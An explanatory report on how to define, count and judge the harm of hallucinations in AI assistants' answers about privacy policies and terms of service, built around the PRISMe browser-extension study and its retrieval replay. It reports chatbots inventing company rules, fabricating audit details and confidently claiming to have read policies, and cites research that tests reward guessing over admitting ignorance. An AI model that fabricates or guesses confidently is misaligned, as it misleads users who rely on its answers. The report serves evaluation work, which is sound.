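# Hallucinations in AI answers about web services and their policies: how to measure their rate and harm, and when retrieval helps

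## How AI assistants answer questions about web services, and how the answers go wrong

A hallucination is a statement that an AI assistant presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. People ask assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot what a website does with their data, how to delete an account or whether they are due a refund. The correct answer is usually in a document the company has published, such as a privacy policy, terms of service or a help page. Few users have read that document, so a wrong answer is hard for them to notice.

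Some of these answers have cost money. Air Canada's website chatbot told a customer that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. He paid full fares, the airline did not grant the refund, and a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay him about C$812, according to *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI incidents. In April 2025 the support bot of Cursor, an AI coding tool, cited a company rule against using the software on several machines. Co-founder Michael Truell confirmed that no such rule existed, in a reply that PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reproduces, and *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported a wave of cancellations. General-purpose assistants make similar mistakes. Microsoft's Copilot wrongly told the British consumer organisation Which? that travellers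 are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed.

### From a question to an answer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025) describes the steps. The software splits its input into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The network's layers transform those numbers, weighing the relevance of each token to the others, and the final layer produces a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

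Suppose a user types "Does this site sell my data?" The model receives the question as part of its prompt, which is all the text it is given. If the prompt also contains the site's privacy policy, the policy's wording changes how probable each continuation is. Otherwise, the answer comes from patterns the model learned in training. The basic process does not check the finished sentence against the policy in either case.

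Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common tests discourage models from saying they do not know. Most of these tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that developers tune to score well gains by guessing. In the paper's example, an open-source model was asked three times for the first author's birthday, to be given only if known, and gave three different wrong dates. For arbitrary facts like this, Kalai and colleagues also derive a lower bound: after the first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate should be at least the fraction of such facts that appeared only once in the training data. The number of months a small online shop keeps its order records is a similar kind of fact, because a model cannot infer it from a general pattern and few pages repeat it.

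A question about "this site" has no definite answer unless the assistant has been told which site the user means. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of problem with 142 general and specialist questions. They removed the identity of the person or thing each question was about, so that a question naming Geronimo became one about "this chief", and put both versions to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). Without the identity, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer 33.7% of the time. When they did answer, their error rate was 52.0%, compared with 39.1% for the original questions.

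Across both versions, 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The percentages come from those models answering quiz-like questions, so they cannot be used as estimates for questions about web services. They do show that a confident tone is weak evidence of a correct answer. This fits the view in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) that the convincing errors, rather than the obvious ones, are now the real problem.

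### Four ways to set up an assistant

Assistants differ in what the model has in its prompt when it answers, and the same question can go wrong differently in each case.

In the simplest set-up, the model answers from what it learned in training, and the prompt contains only the question and perhaps some general instructions. For a large service, the training data may have included several versions of the policy, along with news stories and forum posts about it, and the answer may blend them. For a small service, the training data may have included almost nothing about the policy. Either way, the answer cannot reflect changes the company made after the training data was collected.

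A developer can instead put the whole policy in the prompt. PRISMe, a browser extension that rates privacy policies and answers questions about them, began this way. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann built it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which accepts 128,000 tokens at once. The longest policy they found took up about a third of that limit (*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs*, 2026).

An AI assistant can answer incorrectly even when it has the full text of a policy. Dewri gave GPT-4o the complete privacy policy of the IEEE, an engineering association, and asked whether a user can opt out of data collection. The policy lets users correct their data and unsubscribe from messages, but does not mention a complete opt-out. The model answered yes and described unsubscribing as a way to opt out of collection.

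In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches the policy, or a larger collection of documents, for passages relevant to the question and puts only those in the prompt for the model to answer from. Freiberger and colleagues later rebuilt PRISMe's chat to use RAG, with at most four passages per question. The user can check the answer against the passages, but the model cannot draw on a clause that the search failed to find.

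With live web search, the assistant sends a query to a search engine and answers from the pages that come back. This is also retrieval, but from the open web instead of a curated collection. The search may find the current policy, but it may also return last year's copy, the version for another country or a blogger's summary, so the choice of document is another source of error. Users cannot always tell which method produced an answer, because an assistant may search the web for one question and answer the next from memory in the same chat.

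### Supported answers and true answers

A handful of terms recur in studies of these errors:

- Source text: the document an answer should rest on. For "Can I return these shoes?" it is the shop's refund terms.
- Hallucination, as defined above: an assistant describes a 30-day refund period at a shop that offers none.
- Faithfulness: whether the source text supports an answer. "The site shares email addresses with advertisers" is faithful if the policy contains a statement to that effect.
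- Factuality: whether an answer is true of the world, whatever the source text says. The same sentence is factual if the site really does share the addresses.
- Unanswerable question: a question whose answer is not in the source text. A participant in the PRISMe study asked "Who are trusted partners?" about a policy that did not define the term.
- Abstention: a reply in which the system says it cannot answer reliably. The rebuilt PRISMe used the sentence "The privacy policy does not provide sufficient context to reliably answer this question."

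Faithfulness and factuality often go together, but an answer can have one without the other. Larkmoor, an invented shop, has a privacy policy from January 2026 that sets a three-year period for keeping order records and contains nothing about encryption. A customer asks whether the checkout page encrypts card numbers in transit, and the assistant answers yes. This is true, as the customer could check in the browser, but the policy does not support it. The customer then asks how long Larkmoor keeps order records, and the assistant answers three years, using a saved copy of the January policy. That answer is faithful to the saved copy but false, because Larkmoor changed the period to five years in June.

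Researchers would agree that the second answer misleads the customer, but they would differ on whether either answer is a hallucination. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) treats conflict with world knowledge and departure from the given material as separate types of hallucination. Another survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), counts additions that cannot be verified against the source as hallucinations, though it notes that they are often accurate.

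*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about Sherlock Holmes to illustrate the disagreement over what counts as a hallucination. A model is given a passage that says Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where he lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general question answering might not, because it is true. Liu and colleagues conclude that a test has to specify what it treats as the truth, how much of that the model can see, and which source takes priority when two conflict.

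For a web service, the first of those choices is not obvious, because the truth might be the current policy or what the company actually does. In *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent*, Xian, Kumar and colleagues (2025) examined more than 2,000 large US banks and found some that used third-party advertising cookies without disclosing them. An assistant that relied on such a bank's policy could give an answer that was faithful to the policy but wrong about the bank. There are also finer classifications, such as the one in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which separates errors a model can avoid when someone rewords the question from errors that persist.

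### Why policies are a difficult source

Much of the difficulty lies in the documents. Pan, LaChance and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 290 papers on privacy documents and found that these documents remain long, vague and hard to read. Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, found that AI companies' own policies averaged 3,346 words, compared with 2,178 for general software in 2019. About 75% of sentences in the 2025 versions contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes". PayPal's policy, which participants explored in the PRISMe study, was far longer, at 41,249 tokens, or roughly 31,000 English words.

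Vague policy wording is hard to turn into a plain answer. If a company's policy states that it "may" share data with partners, an answer that keeps the "may" is little help to the user, but dropping the word goes beyond the text. Dewri calls the latter overstatement and gives the example of "might" becoming "will".

A bare yes or no to "does this site sell my data?" can be right in one sense of "sell" and wrong in another. In early 2025, Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, dropped its blanket promise never to sell user data. Its *An update on our terms of use* explains that the company does not sell data in the way most people understand selling, but that some laws define a sale more broadly. California's definition covers making personal information available to a third party in exchange for money or "other valuable consideration", and Mozilla shares some data with partners to make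 Firefox commercially viable.

Policies also change. Tao and colleagues collected 22 versions of OpenAI's privacy policy dated between February 2021 and June 2025, or about one every two and a half months. Some changes reverse the answer to a common question, sometimes only in certain countries. Fortune (2025) reported that from 16 December 2025 Meta would use people's conversations with its AI chatbot to personalise advertisements, but not in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea, at least at first.

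LinkedIn moved in stages too. *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026) reports that LinkedIn was already training AI on user data in the United States when it extended the practice to the EU, the UK, Canada and other places, with an opt-out for the newly included users. The correct answer to a question about either company therefore depends on where the user lives, which people seldom mention when they ask.

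Regional rules also affect where a policy puts its information. Brackin (2026), in *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, audited 123 major companies and found 77 whose policies appeared to disclose some practice in specific terms only in a section for residents of a particular region, such as California or the EU. A stricter count left 54. Brackin chose the companies deliberately, so these figures do not give a rate for the web at large, but the pattern can cause wrong answers. Suppose a user in Ohio asks whether a company sells data, and the only explicit statement is in a section for Californians. An assistant that passes over that section may give a falsely reassuring answer, while one that uses it has to work out whether the practice extends to Ohio.

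The main policy also does not always contain all the relevant terms. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) found that all six US chatbot developers it examined governed chat data through a "web of documents" in addition to the main privacy policy. Such documents may contradict each other. Xian and colleagues found that 45.3% of the banks had more than one privacy policy. Of those banks, 55.2% denied in their standard federal notice that they shared data with third parties for marketing, yet disclosed such sharing in another document. An assistant with only the federal notice in its prompt would say that such a bank does not share data for this purpose, and the notice would support that answer.

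Often the policy does not contain what the user wants to know. Companies write policies largely to satisfy the law, while users ask about their own circumstances. One PRISMe participant asked "Did I already consent?", but the answer depends on that person's history with the site, not on the policy. Another asked how often the service checks the security of its system.

A model may fill such a gap with something plausible. The IEEE policy lists 18 types of personal data and, separately, 19 paragraphs of purposes, without always connecting the two. When Dewri asked for the purpose of each type, GPT-4o gave sensible-sounding reasons for emergency contacts and location data, but those reasons were not in the policy. When Dewri asked only for purposes "explicitly stated in the policy", the model marked those items as having none. The original PRISMe also drew on general knowledge when a policy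 lacked the answer, and Freiberger and colleagues note that it did not explicitly tell the user.

Anyone who runs an assistant of this kind, or judges someone else's test of one, therefore needs to answer three questions. How often do its answers contain hallucinations? How harmful would those errors be if users acted on them? Does retrieval reduce them, or does it mostly replace wrong answers with no answer?

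## A worked case: five hallucinations in 368 answers about privacy policies

In the PRISMe study, 5 of the assistant's 368 answers, or about 1.4%, contained hallucinations. Two papers for CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, report this count. The first, *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann, 2025), describes the study and its first results. The full paper, which Freiberger and colleagues published a year later, adds a replay of the same questions with retrieval.

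The researchers set out to learn how people understand and use such a tool, not to measure a hallucination rate. None of the three research questions in the early paper concerned errors. The full paper added a fourth, about the types of error and how far retrieval reduces them.

### How the assistant worked

When a user opens a website, PRISMe finds the site's privacy policy and sends the text to GPT-4o. The model chooses criteria, such as whether the company collects more data than it needs, and scores the policy from 1 to 5 on each. The user sees a green, yellow or red smiley and can open a dashboard with the individual scores. Each criterion has its own chat, and there is a general chat for other questions. In the version that participants used, both kinds of chat put the whole policy in the prompt, even one as long as PayPal's.

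The prompts also contained instructions, which Freiberger and colleagues print in an appendix. In the criterion chats, the model received the policy and its earlier rating, and was told to keep its answers short and on topic. In the general chat, the prompt described the model as a data protection expert "with many years of experience in consumer protection". Neither prompt told the model to answer only from the policy, or to say when the policy did not contain the answer.

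Participants could type or dictate a question, or click one of three suggestions. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, wrote new suggestions after each answer, so some of the study's questions came from a model. Four participants never used a suggestion, while others relied on them heavily.

The software that copied the policies also introduced errors. When Freiberger and colleagues tried it on the 100 most visited websites in their country, it retrieved the policy correctly from 67. From another six it captured only part of the text. If the captured text was very short, PRISMe displayed a question mark instead of a rating, but it treated a longer fragment as a complete policy.

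### Who asked the questions, and what they asked

The researchers recruited 22 people aged 18 to 64 in the German cities of Leipzig and Chemnitz through mailing lists, public events on AI, adult education centres and other channels. The participants' knowledge of data protection ranged from almost none to that of a data protection officer, but all rarely or never read privacy policies. Each spent 60 to 90 minutes in a laboratory and received a €15 gift card.

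After a demonstration and some practice, each participant worked through three scenarios, which took about 30 minutes on average:

- A news subscription: participants explored the privacy practices of the German news site Focus, then those of PayPal as a way to pay for a subscription.
- A book purchase: they compared four online bookshops, including Amazon and the German chain Hugendubel, and decided where they would buy.
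- Free exploration: they looked at any websites they liked.

Participants spent more than three-quarters of this time on the first two scenarios, which used six sites that the researchers had chosen. Each participant asked between 4 and 46 questions, so the most active one accounted for one in eight of the answers.

Participants asked 305 questions in the criterion chats and 63 in the general chat. Of the 305, Freiberger and colleagues counted 89 in chats about data minimisation (collecting no more data than necessary), 48 in chats about transparency and 41 in chats about security. Only three were in chats about how long companies keep data and when they delete it. People may also have asked about deletion in the chats on user rights, which received 30 questions.

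Most questions in the general chat would have fit one of the criterion chats, but 18 would not. Seven of those were requests for recommendations or alternatives, and four were about the model's assessment of a policy. A company's privacy policy is unlikely to contain answers to either kind of question.

### The 60 problematic answers

The researchers examined all 368 answers and found problems in 60 (16.3%). They attributed 17 to the extension and 43 to the language model. The table shows examples they published.

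| Problem | Answers | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Partly copied policy | 13 | The model replied that there were "no clear details about the security measures", but PRISMe had copied only part of the policy. |
| Missing page context | 4 | A user wanted the link to a form. PRISMe had copied the page as plain text, so the model could not see the link. |
| Euphemistic wording | 12 | The model summed up that TikTok shares data mainly internally and with "trusted partners". |
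| Omitted information | 12 | Asked how the policy communicates a practice, the model replied only that the explanation was "under the relevant sections". |
| Generic answer | 8 | Asked how to withdraw consent, the model mentioned "certain settings" and customer service, with no details specific to the site. |
| Hallucination | 5 | The model described a bad privacy policy that it had supposedly read. |
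| Misunderstood question | 4 | A user asked for the complete list of rating categories, and the model offered a summary of the most important ones. |
| Mixed signals | 2 | Asked whether PayPal collects only necessary data, the model said no, then described measures to ensure exactly that. |
| Total | 60 | |

Hallucinations made up one-twelfth of the problems the researchers found. The largest group of problems came from four policies that PRISMe had copied incompletely during free exploration. According to Freiberger and colleagues, the model did not invent details to fill those gaps. Its answers could still mislead, because a user who reads that there are no clear details about security will assume that the company's full policy lacks them too.

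### The hallucinations

One participant asked, "What's the worst privacy policy you've read so far?" The model replied that "one of the worst I've seen was from a small social media app", and called that policy vague and unclear. Readers cannot check the claim because the published excerpt does not name the app. If the participant asked this in the general chat, the instruction to act as an expert with many years of experience may have encouraged the answer. Other hallucinations occurred when participants asked the model how it had evaluated the policies.

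Another participant asked about PayPal's audits and how the company communicates them. The policy did not contain this information, but the model supplied details anyway. Freiberger and colleagues call these hallucinations minor.

The researchers considered only one of the five hallucinations both hard to identify and potentially harmful. The model had recommended an alternative web service, but a user who switched to it for better data protection would have ended up with less.

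In each of these examples, the policy in the prompt did not contain the answer. These errors therefore differ from cases in which a model misreports a relevant clause it was given.

### Who judged the answers, and by what rule

The researchers judged the answers themselves. Two of them independently coded the transcripts of the interviews that followed the scenarios, then discussed their disagreements. The early paper does not describe a similar procedure for the chat answers or report how often two readers agreed on what was a hallucination.

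Freiberger and colleagues did not count correct background knowledge as a hallucination, even when it was missing from the policy. In one case, the model named a real affiliate marketing partner (a business that earns commission by referring customers) that the company's policy had left out, and they list the answer among the model's strengths. They took the same view of its explanations of general subjects such as two-factor authentication.

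This rule suits a tool meant to inform people, since a correct explanation is useful even if it isn't in the policy. But it also makes the count harder to reproduce, because a second reader has to look beyond the policy to check whether each addition is true. A rule that required support in the policy would have classed the answer about the marketing partner as a hallucination.

### What the authors concluded

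In the early paper, Freiberger and colleagues call the hallucinations rare, "typically harmless, and easily identifiable". They suggest that the model could avoid bad recommendations by giving more general guidance, and that retrieval could effectively reduce hallucinations.

The authors also expected some users to be more at risk than others. They sorted participants into four groups based on how they used the tool. Seven participants asked detailed questions and tended to request evidence from the policy, so the authors considered them the least affected. Eight others mixed browsing with specific questions and were fairly critical of the answers. The remaining seven either had little prior knowledge or wanted a quick result, and the authors thought they were the most likely to accept a hallucination.

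PRISMe could display the text it had copied, so participants could check its answers. Freiberger and colleagues report that only two people actively used the text for verification and five never opened it. One participant said in the interview, "Sometimes I doubted whether the given information was from the policy itself."

"Easily identifiable" is therefore mainly the judgement of researchers who had examined all the answers. The study did not test what participants believed afterwards, though comprehension tests were planned for later work.

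Freiberger and colleagues judged omissions to be the most dangerous problem, because a user can hardly notice that an item is missing from a list and may come away with a distorted view of the policy. By their count, omissions were also more than twice as common as hallucinations.

The full paper nevertheless treats hallucinations as a pressing issue for the design of privacy tools and warns that they can mislead users. This concern was one reason for the replay with retrieval. The paper reports no remaining hallucinations after the replay, but more replies that the policy did not provide enough context.

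The paper notes that its sample of 22 people limits how far the results generalise, and that behaviour in a laboratory may differ from everyday use. The news and bookshop scenarios were only examples, and other sites might have produced different conversations. The study also tested only one family of models. The paper recommends comparing others and, as a next step, studying people who use the tool in daily life.

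### An old model

GPT-4o is now an old model. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were still choosing it each day. Developers kept access for longer through the API, the interface that software such as PRISMe uses to send text to a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the API shutdown date for the first version, from May 2024, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that the remaining versions will leave the API on 14 January 2027.

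After that date, other researchers will not be able to repeat the study with the same model through OpenAI's ordinary service. They could ask a current model the same questions, but that would be a new measurement. They could not tell from the original count whether the newer model would hallucinate more or less often.

### Four questions about the figure

Anyone who wants to cite 5 in 368, or to run a similar study, has to deal with four questions:

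- Definition: which answers should count as hallucinations, given that the authors accepted correct additions and put omissions and euphemisms in separate categories?
- Question mix: how much does the count depend on what these participants happened to ask, and about which websites?
- Uncertainty: what true rates are compatible with five observed cases, when the 368 answers came from only 22 people and many concerned the same few policies?
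- Harm: what evidence would justify calling a wrong answer harmless, and who should make that judgement?

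## Deciding what counts as a hallucination

Freiberger and colleagues counted an addition to a privacy policy as a hallucination only if it was wrong. Other researchers also count correct additions or omissions, and some leave out any answer in which the model admits doubt. These rules can give very different counts for the same answers, so evaluators need to choose one before labelling.

### Contradictions and additions

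The oldest distinction, between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, comes from research on machine translation and summaries. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that nobody can verify from the source. If a shop's terms allow returns within 30 days and don't mention postage, "You have 60 days" is an intrinsic hallucination, and "Return postage is free" is an extrinsic one, even if it is true.

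The PRISMe hallucinations that Freiberger and colleagues quote are all additions. A study that counted only contradictions would have missed them.

Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for output inconsistent with the training data or reality. In that sense, the claim about free postage is a hallucination only if it is false. Two studies can therefore report "extrinsic" rates that measure different things.

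Huang and colleagues prefer a different division for today's general-purpose models. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. Faithfulness hallucinations include departures from the supplied text or the user's instructions, and contradictions within the answer. Under this broader definition, a PRISMe reply that summarised the rating categories when the user had asked for all of them could count as a hallucination. So could the reply that first denied and then affirmed that PayPal limits its data collection.

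### How far the rule can move a count

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) measures how differently two rules label the same set of answers. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that the reference answer doesn't support. Under the factual rule, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference answer, or is specific, checkable and false.

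The factual rule and the faithfulness rule give the same result for a correct answer alone, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail. They differ when a correct answer includes a true detail that is missing from the reference. If the reference for the capital of France is "Paris", the reply "Paris, founded in 1887" fails both rules because the date is wrong. The reply "Paris, the capital of France" passes the factual rule but can fail a strict faithfulness rule.

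The researchers collected 900 answers from three small open-weight models to 300 general questions. A human annotator who applied the factual rule found hallucinations in 401 of them (45%). GPT-5.4 labelled 778 of the same answers (86%) as hallucinations when its instructions contained the faithfulness rule, and 430 (48%) when they contained the factual rule. The GPT-5.4 totals are calculated from the published error counts.

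Much of this gap comes from the short reference answers, since almost any full sentence says more than the word "Paris". A privacy policy of several thousand words supports far more of what an assistant might add, so the gap should usually be smaller. It could still be large for questions the policy doesn't answer, where anything the model says beyond "the policy does not cover this" is an addition.

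Valjakka and colleagues accept that support from the source is often the right target for summaries and retrieval-augmented generation, and they do not argue that the factual rule is always better. They object to studies that set out to measure either factual accuracy or support from the source but then label the other.

### Counting only confident errors

A stricter definition excludes answers in which the model expresses doubt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, by Hazel Kim and colleagues, counts an incorrect answer as a hallucination only if it is confident, meaning only that it contains no explicit sign of uncertainty. Kim and colleagues argue that, unlike a flat assertion, "I'm not sure, but maybe" warns the reader to check.

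Most of the field defines hallucination differently. Kim and colleagues examined 91 text-focused papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% defined hallucination as any factual error, 35% as a confident or plausible error, 21% as a departure from a supplied source, and 4% as inconsistency within a response. The team also surveyed 24 people who had been first authors on such papers. All but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

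Kim and colleagues then divide confident errors according to whether the model can produce the right answer when someone words the question differently. Their re-elicitation test works as follows:

1. Put a question with a known answer to the model. If the response is correct, there is nothing to classify.
2. Put about ten paraphrases to the same model. They must mean the same as the original and contain no hints. Use settings under which the model nearly always picks its most probable next token, so that chance plays little part.
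3. Mark each response as correct, uncertain or confidently wrong.
4. If any paraphrase produces the correct answer, label the original error a semantic illusion. The model had access to the answer but did not give it for the original wording.
5. If no response is correct but at least one expresses uncertainty, label the case expressed uncertainty. It does not count as a hallucination.
6. If every response is confidently wrong, label the error a confabulation. The model probably lacks the information or cannot reach it.

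The number ten comes from an experiment with 30 paraphrases per question. Labels based on about ten paraphrases agreed well with labels based on all 30, with a kappa of about 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). Testing more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not the other way, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model cannot reach the answer.

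The labels can help a developer choose a remedy. Seven methods based on the model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge did better on confabulations, correcting about 20%. These results come from two fairly small models answering general-knowledge questions without documents.

One difficulty in using the test on answers about web services is that its label describes how a model handles a question across many wordings, while a user sees a single answer. Suppose an assistant confidently gives a customer the wrong refund period, then replies "I don't know" to one of the ten paraphrases of the question. If none of the other replies is correct, the label is "expressed uncertainty", although the customer received a confident error.

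The instructions matter for the same reason. When Kim and colleagues added a version of the prompt that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of the classified cases, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%.

Unanswerable questions are the other difficulty. Quiz questions have a correct answer, but the best reply to a question about a policy may be that the policy does not contain the information. The test would class that reply as uncertainty, so anyone who adapts the test for policies should mark the reply as correct when the question is unanswerable.

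### A labelling procedure for web services

Labellers first need a fixed source text, with its date and the country it applies to. Liu and colleagues recommend a reference with defined limits and a recorded version, because no single source contains everything that is true. Labellers should also record how much of that text the model received. They can then make five decisions in order.

1. **What claims does the answer make?** Split it into statements that someone could check one at a time. "Larkmoor shares your email address with advertisers and keeps your orders for three years" contains two claims. Keep any hedges, because "this is probably true" and "this is true" are different claims.
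2. **Is each claim in the source text?** Mark it as supported, contradicted or absent. A paraphrase counts as support, but an overstatement, such as "shares" where the policy has "may share", does not.
3. **Is each claim true of the service today?** Mark it as true, false or unknown, using the current policy, the help pages and the product itself. Check supported claims too, since the source text may be out of date, as Larkmoor's saved policy was.
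4. **Did the model signal doubt about the claim?** "I could not find this in the policy, but" is a signal of doubt. "Larkmoor may share your address" usually isn't, because the "may" comes from the policy and describes what the company allows itself to do.
5. **Is something material missing?** This decision concerns the whole answer. An omission is material if the source text contains the information, it bears on the question, and it could change what the user does. An answer that explains how to get a refund but leaves out the 14-day deadline has a material omission.

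The fifth decision adapts a definition from *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of AI-written instructions for patients leaving hospital. The study defines an omission as missing information that was clinically salient, present in the reference text and necessary for safe and effective care. Without a limit like this, every short answer would contain omissions.

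Under the factual rule, an answer is a hallucination if it contains a false claim, even if the rest is correct. If the source text supported the false claim, labellers should also record an outdated source, because the remedy is to update the document. A true claim that is absent from the source is a correct addition. If a claim is absent from the source and nobody can establish whether it is true, it is an unverified addition, which Liu and colleagues would keep separate from a false one. Labellers should record signs of doubt and material omissions in separate columns, so that readers who prefer another definition can recount the hallucinations.

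### The procedure applied to PRISMe

The table applies these decisions to four of the answers that Freiberger and colleagues quote and one that they describe.

| Answer | In the policy? | True? | Doubt? | Material omission? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PayPal "undergoes external audits and reviews" to check its anonymisation | No | Unknown | No | No | Unverified addition |
| Another news site "respects your privacy more" | No | Unknown | No | No | Unverified addition |
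| "One of the worst I've seen was from a small social media app" | No | No sign of any such review | No | No | Hallucination |
| The practice is explained "under the relevant sections" | Apparently | Apparently | No | Yes | Omission |
| The company works with a certain affiliate marketing partner | No | Yes | Not reported | No | Correct addition |

The answer about audits makes two claims. The first, that PayPal undergoes external audits, may well be true, since a large payment company very probably has some. The second, that these audits check its anonymisation, is much more specific. Freiberger and colleagues call the details fabricated because the policy did not contain them, but they do not report what PayPal's auditors examine. By their own rule, the answer would not be a hallucination if both claims were correct.

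The model wrote that the user "might consider" another news site, which softens the recommendation but expresses no doubt that the site respects privacy more. The published quotation leaves out the site's name, so readers cannot check the claim. In the one case the researchers judged potentially harmful, the model recommended a service with weaker data protection, so that answer is a hallucination under either rule.

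Splitting answers into claims can also expose problems in replies that Freiberger and colleagues placed in other categories. In one reply, which they classed as euphemistic, the model told a user that TikTok "mainly" shares data internally and with trusted partners. But "mainly" is also a claim about proportions, and if the policy gives none, it is an unsupported addition.

For the answers based on partly copied policies, the label depends on whether the answer is checked against the copied fragment or the full policy. "There are no clear details about the security measures" may be faithful to the fragment, but it is false about the company's policy if the full text describes those measures. A test of the model alone would use the fragment, while a test of PRISMe as a product would use the full policy.

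### How the PRISMe count changes

The partial recount below uses the published categories and assumes that each problematic answer belongs to only one, as the researchers' total of 60 implies.

| What counts as a hallucination | Answers | Share of 368 |
|---|---:|---:|
| The researchers' rule | 5 | 1.4% |
| Also misunderstood questions and mixed signals | 11 | 3.0% |
| Also omissions | 17 | 4.6% |
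| Also omissions and generic answers | 25 | 6.8% |
| Also correct additions | At least 6 | At least 1.6% |

Each row after the first counts the original five plus only the answers in the categories it names. The figure of 17 includes all 12 answers that left out relevant information. Freiberger and colleagues do not report how many of these omissions would have misled a user. If only misleading omissions count, the total is between 5 and 17.

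The paper describes correct additions, which it calls "helpful hallucinations", but doesn't report how many there were, so nobody can recount them from the published figures. The answer about the marketing partner is one example, so the table gives a minimum of six.

The replay with retrieval hints at how many correct additions there might be. Freiberger and colleagues judged that 45 of the 339 questions they replayed asked for information outside the policy. Some of the original answers to these questions probably relied on general knowledge, but others may have said that the policy did not cover the point. The model could also have added background facts to answers that the policy did support. So 45 is neither an estimate of the number of correct additions nor an upper limit on it.

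Counting only confident errors could remove some of the original five, but the papers quote too few of them in full to check. The re-elicitation test also needs the model's responses to paraphrases, which the papers do not report.

The definition affects the result of the replay too. Freiberger and colleagues report no hallucinations among the system's 196 answers. They separately list one factual mistake, in which the model drew a wrong conclusion from the correct passage. If a hallucination is any false statement that a model presents as fact, that mistake counts as one, and the rate is one in 196.

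### Narrow and broad definitions

Kim and colleagues argue for a narrow definition partly because readers have no cue to check a confident error. They are also concerned with what research measures, because they found that uncertainty-based detection methods gave the highest hallucination scores, on average, to responses in which the model had already expressed doubt. A developer could therefore believe that a detector was finding hallucinations when it was mostly flagging admissions of ignorance.

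However, a narrow count can make a poor assistant look good. A developer could lower the count by adding "this may be inaccurate" to every reply, but that would not help users decide which ones to check. Similarly, Liu and colleagues point out that a system that abstains avoids a false statement but leaves the task undone. For example, a user who asks how to delete an account would still not know how.

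Kim and colleagues recommend reporting expressed uncertainty as a separate figure, which largely addresses this objection because blanket hedging would sharply raise that figure.

Supporters of a broad definition base it on what the user ends up believing. *HAD* (2025), which presents detection models, lists "Information Omission" as a type of hallucination. *Beyond Facts* (2025) counts a response as a hallucination if the model leaves out part of what the user asked for. *Disentangling Prompt Element Level Risk Factors for Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health advice, describes omission as an often silent failure and argues for treating it as a primary safety outcome.

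Dewri gives an example from the IEEE privacy policy. When asked what information the IEEE may share with third parties, GPT-4o described the circumstances of sharing but left out specifics such as credit card data and conference registrations. When asked to read each paragraph and list the items, it included more of them, but not all. The first answer contained no obvious falsehood, but a reader could easily have underestimated what the IEEE shares.

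Putting omissions and false statements into one total is a problem because they call for different checks and often different remedies. A labeller can find a false statement by examining what the answer contains, but finding an omission requires knowing what a complete answer would have contained, which is harder to agree on. Dewri also asked whether the IEEE would erase personal data on request under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The model said yes but did not mention the law's exceptions. Whether this is an omission depends on whether the source text is the policy alone or includes the law.

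A combined rate can also stay the same while false statements become rarer and omissions more common. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, avoids this problem by reporting the two rates separately. Hallucinations fell from 33.6% with a single model to 20.6% with several models working together, and omissions fell from 38.5% to 24.5%. Reporting them separately shows that omissions were more common in both set-ups, without changing what "hallucination" means.

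It is also disputed whether a correct detail counts as a hallucination when the source doesn't contain it. A response fails under the labelling instructions in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026), a paper on hallucination detectors, if it includes any unsupported detail, however plausible, but not if it leaves information out. This rule makes sense when users rely on the assistant to report what a document contains, because a model that adds facts freely will sometimes add wrong ones. But it also penalises correct background explanations, such as PRISMe's account of two-factor authentication.

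The right choice depends on what the result is for. A company that promises answers drawn only from its policy should count every unsupported claim, including true ones. A consumer tool that is also meant to explain and advise should be judged by the factual rule, with correct additions recorded separately. Researchers who compare models or test detectors have good reason to count only confident errors.

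Someone deciding whether to release an assistant to the public needs a separate count of every type of problem. For PRISMe, that would mean reporting the 5 hallucinations alongside the 12 omissions, and going back to the transcripts to count the correct additions.

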